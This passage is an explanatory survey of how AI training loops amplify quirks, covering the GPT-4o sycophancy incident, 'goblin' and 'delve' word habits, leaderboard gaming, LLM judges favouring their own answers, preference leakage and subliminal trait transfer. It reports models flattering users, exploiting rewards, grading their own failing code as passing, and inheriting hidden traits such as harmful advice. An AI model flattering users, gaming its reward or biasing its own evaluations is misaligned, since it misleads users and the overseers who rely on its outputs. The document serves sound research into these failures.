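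OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

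An invented example shows how a small change of this kind can matter. Suppose flattery raises an answer's user-feedback score by 1 point and lowers its score on the primary signal by 0.4. If user feedback has 25% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.05 points. If user feedback has 35%, flattery raises the overall score by 0.09 points. Training then pushes the policy towards flattery, even though users like it no more than before.

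OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A button press records how someone felt about one answer, not whether the advice turned out well. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Thumbs-down data is easier to defend, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

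OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But these users were much like the people whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train the model, so they were poorly placed to notice its sycophancy. Similarly, in work by Wang and colleagues, a policy that had learned to praise itself did well on a test scored by another language model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

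By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plausibly caused the sycophancy, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the Nerdy reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Nothing in either account suggests that users came to want more flattery during the few days the update lasted, so this too looks like exploitation.

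TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users think ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Egy korszak véget ér* said OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

### Leaderboards with many voters

Public leaderboards let a crowd judge models. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks the models from these votes. As with hired raters, individual tastes mostly cancel out, so the tastes that voters share still affect the ranking.

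Leaderboard votes can act as selection even when they aren't used in training. A developer that builds several versions of a model and releases the one voters like best is doing a slow form of best-of-*n* sampling, choosing among whole models instead of answers.

Arena's operators introduced a correction for style in 2024. The usual ranking method gives each model a strength, similar to a reward model's score. The correction adds terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that. If their answers were equally long, A would win only about 54% of the time. Length had the largest effect of these features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

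This correction doesn't separate longer answers that deserved their extra votes from those that didn't. It also adjusts only for the features on its list, so a developer can still gain votes with charming answers.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation in Arena, where it came second. The version that Meta released for download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. A developer can show voters a model with features that attract votes and release one without them, whereas a peacock has to carry his train everywhere.

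### Where "delve" came from

The most widely noticed habit of chatbots is overusing certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more often than human authors when it wrote abstracts. One of them, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in four years.

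Juzek and Ward checked whether chatbots use these words so often only because their training text does. They could not see that text, so they looked at likely sources, including scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, and found the 21 words far rarer there than in ChatGPT's writing. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of countries such as Nigeria, where AI companies hire raters, and found no sign that any variety of English especially favours these words. But this test could easily have missed a real difference, because most of their samples of regional English held only about a million words, and a word that people use once in a million words might appear once in such a sample or not at all.

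The other main suspected cause is human feedback. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. Meta had trained one version only to predict text and had trained the other further, partly on human preferences. The further-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to chatbots, 28 were more common in its writing.

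This places the cause somewhere in Meta's later training, but that training also included imitation of example answers. Juzek and Ward set imitation aside because nobody had shown that it contributes to overused words. OpenAI has since found "goblin" and other creature words in this kind of data, which is a reason to reconsider imitation as a cause.

To test human feedback directly, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract contained more of the suspect words. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workforce that AI companies use. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the abstract with more of the suspect words.

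They report this as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between texts, gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a gap that could well be chance.

Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain the overuse. A 52.4% win rate amounts to a bonus of about 0.1 points on the scale used to fit reward models. Under the formula in the section on training runs, with a penalty weight of 0.1, that bonus would make a rare feature about 2.6 times as common. To make one 84 times as common, the weight would have to be about 0.02. Real raters might have stronger preferences than these participants, especially if they are in a hurry and treat impressive words as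 a rough guide to quality. If they don't, something else must be contributing to the overuse.

Readers may also turn against a word once they recognise it. In the 2024 study, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the 21 words and showed no clear preference overall. But when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the version without it. In the 2025 study, abstracts heavy in such words won 54.5% of the time if they didn't contain "nuanced" and 46.6% if they did. Juzek and Ward noticed both patterns only after designing the experiments, so the patterns need confirming. If they hold up, some evaluators come to dislike a word as it spreads, which works against runaway selection. Other evidence suggests that people pick up chatbots' vocabulary, which could have the opposite effect.

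### What incident reports can establish

A developer can trace a habit to a reward much more easily than an outsider can. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking five GPT models simple questions, ten times each, to see whether they would mention goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten, and GPT-5.5 never did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* argues that this is evidence against human feedback as the cause, and leans towards a habit that coding personas sometimes bring out. Yet OpenAI's figures show that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Arena also reported seeing the rise in creature words in its own traffic, where the models had no instruction to suppress them. The post's questions were about creatures and favourite words, whereas the habit mostly showed up in metaphors.

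OpenAI used its training records to compare outputs for the same task and track the habit through a training run, but it did not repeat the run without the suspected reward, as in a controlled experiment. The goblin account is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it: the concentration in Nerdy responses, the scores, the parallel rise in other responses and the contents of the training data. The GPT-4o account relies more on the company's judgement about which of several changes mattered.

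Published incidents are also an uneven sample. Users noticed the goblins because they were funny and the flattery because it was disturbing, but a slight preference for one kind of argument over another might never attract attention. OpenAI may now publish more awkward cases. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing misaligned behaviour quickly, whether or not it has explained or fixed the behaviour.

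Some quirks remain unexplained even after an investigation. OpenAI found that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, but not why it did, or why "goblin" did so much better than "frog". Readers of the blog post pointed out that programmers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins and gnomes. That could explain why the model already used such words, but not why the reward favoured them. The source of "delve" is still uncertain. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes a newer habit and suggests a possible cause, which only OpenAI can check.

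## Evidence that judges come to resemble the systems they judge

Runaway requires a judge's preferences to change in response to the policy, and OpenAI's accounts of its two incidents don't show this. Such a change could come through something like shared inheritance (*B*), if a model with a habit also favors that habit in the answers it judges. It could also come through exposure (Ψ), if judges adjust to the outputs they see.

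### Judges that favour their own answers

The best-known early evidence comes from a study of news summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024). It reported that language models show *self-preference*, meaning that they rate their own text above other text that people find equally good. All three models tested could also pick out their own text more than half of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with it, which suggested that a judge favours its own text because it recognises it.

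Later studies compared judges' votes with known correct answers, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. But a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to identify the better of two answers, and a judge that picks at random will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, even with no bias toward its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, it had shown no preference for its own answers. They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 mostly older models, and it accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

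The result reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained on general-knowledge questions, where Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than for other models' wrong answers.

The control also helps explain a disagreement about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined votes of three other models as its standard and found that small models favoured their own answers most. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's win rate was 42 points higher by its own judgements than by the standard, compared with 2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a small model that picks winners more or less at random will also give its own poor answers far more wins than they deserve. On prompts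 from the same benchmark, Roytburg and colleagues found no excess for the smallest model and 9 points for the larger one.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own author with its average rank from the other seven judges. Because both ranks are for the same answer, the difference between them doesn't reflect how well the answer was written.

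All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places, while Qwen 3.8 27B moved its own up by about a third of a place. Counting wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and its bias was only about one place.

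Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for this test. The judges therefore don't seem to need to be told who wrote an answer to show the bias, and they may just like their own writing style.

None of this shows that the judges were wrong about their own answers, and a planned check by physicians is unfinished. But some judges are clearly wrong on tasks where a program can check the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had models decide whether computer code would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. This may reflect a failure to see its own errors more than a preference for its own code, since a programmer who misreads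 a specification will write faulty code and then believe that it works. Self-preference also isn't universal. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, two Llama judges were less lenient towards their own answers than towards those of unrelated models.

Self-preference corresponds to *B* in the runaway model and is usually positive. Its size is unknown because these studies mostly compare finished models at one moment instead of measuring how much preference changes when the trait changes. They also treat everything about a model's answers as a single trait.

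A better test would follow the stalk-eyed fly experiment, in which changing the ornament also changed the preference. Researchers could train a model to write more lists, without training it to judge anything, and then check whether it scores lists higher than before.

### Familiar text

Judges may favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives each token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each token a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability.

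*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that nearly all the judges tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. Self-preference could therefore be a sensory bias, a side effect of a general preference for predictable writing.

Familiarity is probably only part of the cause. When a judge compared answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

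If familiarity does matter, it automatically links the judge's preference to the trait, because training that makes a habit more probable also makes it more familiar. Suppose a judge starts as a copy of the policy and scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability of its main feature. One round of training then raises a feature from 60% of answers to 69%, under the formula in the section on training runs with a penalty weight of 1. A second round with the same judge raises it to 77%. If the developer instead replaces the judge with a copy of the new policy before the second round, and measures the penalty from that policy, the feature reaches 84%.

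With the original judge, the log odds of the feature rise by the same amount each round, but with the updated judge they double each round, which is runaway. However, a feature that starts in 30% of answers falls to 16% after one round, because the judge finds answers without it more familiar. A familiarity bias therefore favours whatever is already usual. If a model typically writes three bullet points, a judge that shares the model's tastes would find three more familiar than six. This kind of runaway can make a common habit universal, but it gives no reason to expect the habit to become more extreme, as a peacock's train might.

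Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on this kind of score, the log probability a judge gave each output. When the judge was built from the same model as the policy, its scores were almost perfectly correlated with the policy's own log probabilities. Training then made typical outputs more common and rare ones rarer. In the runaway model's terms, *G* shrinks and the process runs out of variation.

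### Preferences that follow the training data

A policy can also acquire features that a judge likes by learning from text written by that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies, called students, against one another.

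The score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The final score averages this result with the one for Gemini's student, calculated the same way.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, but that doesn't prove these two judges were impartial, because two judges that favor the same student would also get a score of zero.

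The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, with Mistral models as students and GPT and Gemini models as judges.

| Writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
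| A model from the judge's family, of a similar generation | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, of a more distant generation | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the features can be copied twice with little loss. The last two rows show that model family is a poor predictor of whether two models share preferences.

The training method also mattered. The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' comparisons of answers instead of imitating their text, and it was slightly negative when the students only saw a few examples in the prompt, with no training. Leakage was therefore strongest with imitation, which is also how OpenAI's goblins got into GPT-5.5's training data.

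Judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, though a small classifier trained to identify which student had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Much of the leakage seems to come from style and format. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in self-preference. After a rewrite into one common style, the excess wins that Llama 3.1 8B gave itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

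Preference leakage also corresponds to a positive *B*, since a common source supplies both the student's habits and the judge's preference for them. But the judges in these experiments never changed, so there was no feedback from student to judge. For that to happen, a developer would have to build the next judge from the student or from text the student wrote.

Chen and colleagues came closer to changing a judge. They trained two different models on the same data, and each model then favoured its own answers less. The models' preferences may have converged, or their answers may have become so similar that each model had less reason to favour its own. Having both models re-grade a set of answers from before the training would distinguish between these explanations.

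### Traits hidden in numbers

Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a judge trained on a policy's outputs could pick up the policy's quirks even if the developer filters the text first. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student often came to name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

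The effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with Qwen2.5-7B in which the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, chose them in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait changes its internal calculations, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights adjusts them to produce those numbers, the changes tend to make it more like the teacher in other ways too. A student with different starting weights can match the numbers through unrelated changes.

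Transfer fails in many conditions. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. It disappeared when the add-on was too large or when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained under Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models and could not transfer a more complex belief, such as that AI is superior to humans.

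Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that neither LoRA nor shared weights is as essential as these results suggest. They found transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights. They also trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers with different starting weights and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

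Some of the signal is simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in one group of models and 5% to 36% in another.

If a developer trains a judge on a policy's outputs, subliminal learning would act as a positive Ψ, because the judge's preferences would shift towards the policy's. Of the evidence here, the subliminal learning experiments come closest to measuring how much one model's preferences move when it learns from another, but they measure which animal a student model names rather than how it scores other models' answers. The results also vary too much with the model and the training method to give a single value for Ψ. The main risk seems to be a judge built from the same base model as the policy.

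Hidden traits can also pass from judge to policy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers and a judge with a favourite animal chose between them. Training on these choices moved the neutral model towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices moved it away. The result was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect, but the judge had the same instructions in both rounds, so this was exploitation.

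Kim and Choi tested the same direction with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives only a score for each of its own outputs. They tried 48 combinations of models, animals and methods, and the policy picked up the judge's favourite animal in 17. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7% between policies trained by judges with opposite favourites. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. Those judges' preferences did affect their scores, but they scored different strings of numbers or syllables highly from those that would have shifted the policy towards their favourite animal.

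In the runaway model, this direction is part of *a*, the force of choice. It gives a judge another way to shape a policy but doesn't change the judge's own taste.

### What exposure does to people

Human comparisons still shape many judges, and the people who make those comparisons also read chatbot text in their daily lives. If this reading changes what they like, the effect is Ψ in its original sense.

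There is good evidence that people's language has changed. The spread of "delves" through biomedical abstracts is hard to interpret because chatbots may have written much of that text. Speech is better evidence because people can't paste chatbot text into a conversation. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers in recorded academic talks used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after ChatGPT's release, though some may have been reading from scripts a chatbot helped write.

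*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes a broader effect, in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and so entrench them. It reports that real conversations with GPT models suddenly became less diverse after new versions were released, and stayed less diverse. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead existing users to use it for different tasks. A narrower range of conversation also doesn't show that people have come to prefer the model's style.

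People can use a word more often without preferring it. A scientist may say "delve" because it comes to mind first, yet mark it down in a student's essay. Someone else may never use headings but come to think an answer looks unfinished without them. Only the second person would pass a stronger preference on to a reward model. Juzek and Ward measured preference, but they tested each group of readers only once, so their results can't show whether exposure had changed anyone's taste.

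People also seem to tire of a style they recognise. There were complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliarity, and some readers in Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment turned against "delve". If such reactions grow with exposure, Ψ is negative for these features and works against runaway. Ψ could still be positive for features that readers don't notice, such as a standard way of ordering an argument. Developers who remove only the habits that people complain about would leave these unnoticed features in place.

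An experiment could determine whether Ψ is positive or negative. Researchers could randomly assign raters to two groups and have them read answers for several weeks, with lists in 30% of the answers for one group and 80% for the other. Both groups would then choose between pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have a list. Suppose the 30% group chooses the list 55% of the time. If the 80% group chooses it 58% of the time, its preference is higher by about 0.12 on the log-odds scale used to fit reward models. Dividing by the 0.5 difference in exposure gives a Ψ of about 0.24. If the 80% group chooses the list only 52% of the time, Ψ is about −0.24. The sign may well differ between groups of raters, as it did between populations of one cricket species.

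A language-model judge with fixed weights doesn't start rating a quirk lower because it has seen it many times before. If people's boredom limits some quirks, developers who replace human raters with language models will lose that limit unless they keep collecting new human comparisons.

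## Experiments with repeated rounds of judging and training

A quirk can escalate only over several rounds, and most of the training runs described so far have just one. Researchers have also studied loops in which each round's outputs affect the next round's training. These loops differ mainly in what the developer renews between rounds.

The simplest loop retrains only the policy. The judge's preference for lists, say, is then as strong in the tenth round as in the first, so the policy can exploit this preference but not change it. A developer can instead refit the judge each round to fresh human labels on the latest policy's answers. The policy then affects which answers people compare, but people still decide which one wins. If the developer builds the new judge from the policy's outputs without any labels, nothing outside the loop stops the judge's preferences from following the policy's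 habits. If a single model both writes the answers and judges them, every update to the policy also changes the judge.

Training loops without fresh human labels are becoming more attractive as expert labelling gets more expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last. This definition allows a separate reward model if the process is automatic.

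### Retraining on outputs that people pick

The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from outputs that people have already selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers repeat this cycle of selection and training while the users' preference stays fixed.

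In their model, a user sees several outputs and picks one, and the probability of picking each output is proportional to exp(reward). The next model learns to imitate the picks. If the user chooses from many outputs, each round has the same effect as ideal training with a penalty weight of 1 in the formula from the section on training runs.

If a feature adds half a point to the reward, each round therefore multiplies its odds of appearing by about 1.65. A feature like this that starts in 1% of outputs will be in about 60% after ten rounds.

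Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of picking and imitating have the same effect as one run of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/*t*, even though nobody in this loop trains a reward model or optimises against a score. Ten rounds of mild selection are equivalent to a single run with a weight of 0.1, and the effective penalty keeps getting weaker as the loop continues.

They also prove that the average of exp(reward) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance among the outputs. The variance then shrinks to zero, and only the highest-scoring outputs remain.

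Ferbach and colleagues tested this on small pictures of ten kinds of object, generating 50,000 each round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show a plane, planes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whichever class it predicted. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. A judge can therefore reduce variety even when it has not been given a preference for any class.

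Mixing in real pictures prevented this. When they made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose for a while and then levelled off. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the selection was malicious. In an early study, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf retrained language models on their own logical expressions, which a program could check. The expressions were correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed this loss of diversity but did not stop it.

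### Fresh labels for the judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labeller, and the judges were much smaller models with 70 or 160 million. Each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the labeller picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a new judge, starting from the same base model each time, and trained a policy against it.

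In the first round, the labeller's score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between the judge's score and the labeller's also narrowed with each round. But the improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

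Fitting judges to the labels from all rounds helped most, and worked better than fitting them only to the latest labels. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. But judges fitted only to the latest labels also did better than the first round's judges, so using comparisons from a recent policy helps too.

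The starting point for each round's policy also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average score from the labeller never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the labels combined in the same way, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. Policies that started partway between the two improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

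This is good evidence that fresh labels can correct a judge. But the simulated labeller's preferences never changed, whereas human labellers might get used to a policy's habits or tire of them. In the runaway model's terms, the labeller's exposure effect, Ψ, was zero. Wolf and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with the labeller's only in aggregate, so one quirk could have grown while the average error shrank.

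In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed a single feature instead. They prepared a policy whose better answers tended to contain a particular word, and had GPT-4.1 rank its answers by quality. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained the word, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. But a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with the word in 77% of such pairs, because the word had tended to appear in the policy's better answers.

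Hahm and colleagues then repeated the process for five rounds, adding new rankings to the old ones and restarting the policy from the same model each time. In each of the first three rounds, training quickly made the word appear in nearly every answer. The word spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth.

The loop had limited itself because, once almost every answer contained the word, both answers in a new pair usually had it, and the new rankings no longer trained the reward model to favour it. As these pairs accumulated, the comparisons that linked the word to winning became a smaller share of the data. This correction had a drawback, because the word still accompanied quality in the restarted policy, and the answers improved more slowly in the fifth round too. Hahm and colleagues directly measured how much the reward model favoured the word in the first round, but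 the explanation for the later decline is based on the make-up of the comparisons.

Fresh labels may also fail to correct a judge that is too simple to learn from them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, 2026) point out that ordinary training adjusts the policy as though the judge were fixed, even though the policy's answers will become training data for the next judge. They derive the term this leaves out, which describes how each answer would shift the judge's later scores. They argue that without this term, a policy keeps moving towards whatever the judge currently overrates, and refitting the judge on those answers can reinforce its errors.

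Accurate labels on an overrated answer should lower its score, but a judge with too little capacity may be able to correct one error only by making another elsewhere. In small simulations where the true reward was known, Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of failure was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true reward. Larger reward models could do substantially better.

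Their remedy estimates the missing term by comparing the current judge's scores with those of the previous version. If an answer's score has just fallen, the judge was probably overrating it, so the method lowers that answer's reward a little more. They tried this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a separate frozen model supplying the labels. The corrected policy did slightly better in a comparison on 817 questions, judged by a third language model, winning 242, losing 201 and tying the rest. A version that could consult the labeller directly won 440 and lost 256.

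The re-marking test for runaway likewise requires scoring the same answers with successive versions of a judge. Gauthier and colleagues used those scores to steer the policy, but they could also be used to check whether a particular preference was growing.

### A taste that follows the outputs

Ferbach and colleagues kept the users' preference fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it drift towards whatever the model produced:

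new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features of the new outputs

If β is 0.01, users' taste moves 1% of the way towards the latest outputs each round. This is a gradual version of the exposure effect that Bailey and Moore proposed for animals.

When the model trains only on outputs that users have picked, the loop can end with the model producing a single kind of output and users preferring that kind. Any kind of output can become that one kind if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' taste. Mixing in enough reference data, which users have not selected, makes the loop settle in the same state wherever it starts.

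The mathematical guarantee is extremely conservative. The share of picked outputs it allows in the training data depends on how sharply users discriminate, and at the setting used in the main image experiments, that share is less than one part in ten billion. In the experiments, picked outputs made up 10% of the data, and the ten classes of picture still stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the worst case.

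With no reference data, simulated users who started out wanting planes had more than 95% planes by the 20th round. Users who started out wanting cats drove the model towards cats. A fixed preference would probably have given much the same result, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues, so this is not clear evidence of runaway. The simulated users also began with the strongest preference the model allows, so their preference could not grow stronger. Changing β altered how fast their taste moved but not the general pattern.

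A better test of runaway would start with users who only slightly prefer planes and compare a drifting preference with a fixed one. Researchers would also need to measure β in real people, since Wei and colleagues assumed the rule for how taste changes.

Their reference data corrects the policy, not the users, so it acts like survival selection on the ornament, and the preference then follows. Developers can also choose the data to protect particular outputs. In one run, two-thirds of the training data was picked outputs, and the remaining third was reference data weighted towards four classes at risk of disappearing. After 20 rounds, each of the four still had a share above 8%. When evenly balanced reference data made up half of the training data instead, all four fell below 8%.

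### Traits passed from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked whether a trait grows stronger when models repeatedly learn from their predecessors. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave each language model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, or pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA. Another language model scored how strongly each trait showed on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

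In two of the three loops, each new model started from the original model and learned to imitate its predecessor's outputs. The outputs were either answers to users or free-form documents, which stood in for the AI-written web pages that future models will train on. Traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 trials with documents amplified a trait.

The exceptions depended on small details of the setup and on chance. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 of its predecessor's answers. With 26 examples at the start, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. One of the runs in which optimism had grown was repeated ten times with the same first model but different random choices, and the growth never recurred. For sycophancy, growth recurred in five of ten such repeats, but in none when the first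 model was also retrained. With larger samples of 250 or 1,000 answers, traits stayed steady instead of growing.

This is reassuring, but these loops copied answers without a judge. Nothing selected answers with more of the trait, so it was unlikely to grow except by chance. OpenAI's training, by contrast, rewarded goblins before they entered the next model's training data. The 12 cases in 270 are also not an estimate of how often real training amplifies a trait, because the trials searched through different settings, most of them with very little data.

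Traits did grow reliably in the third loop, which used preference training. Every comparison paired a winning answer from the previous round's model with a losing answer from the original model. Each round continued training the previous round's model. Superstitious optimism and bliss increased across a wide range of settings and reached the top of the scale in some runs.

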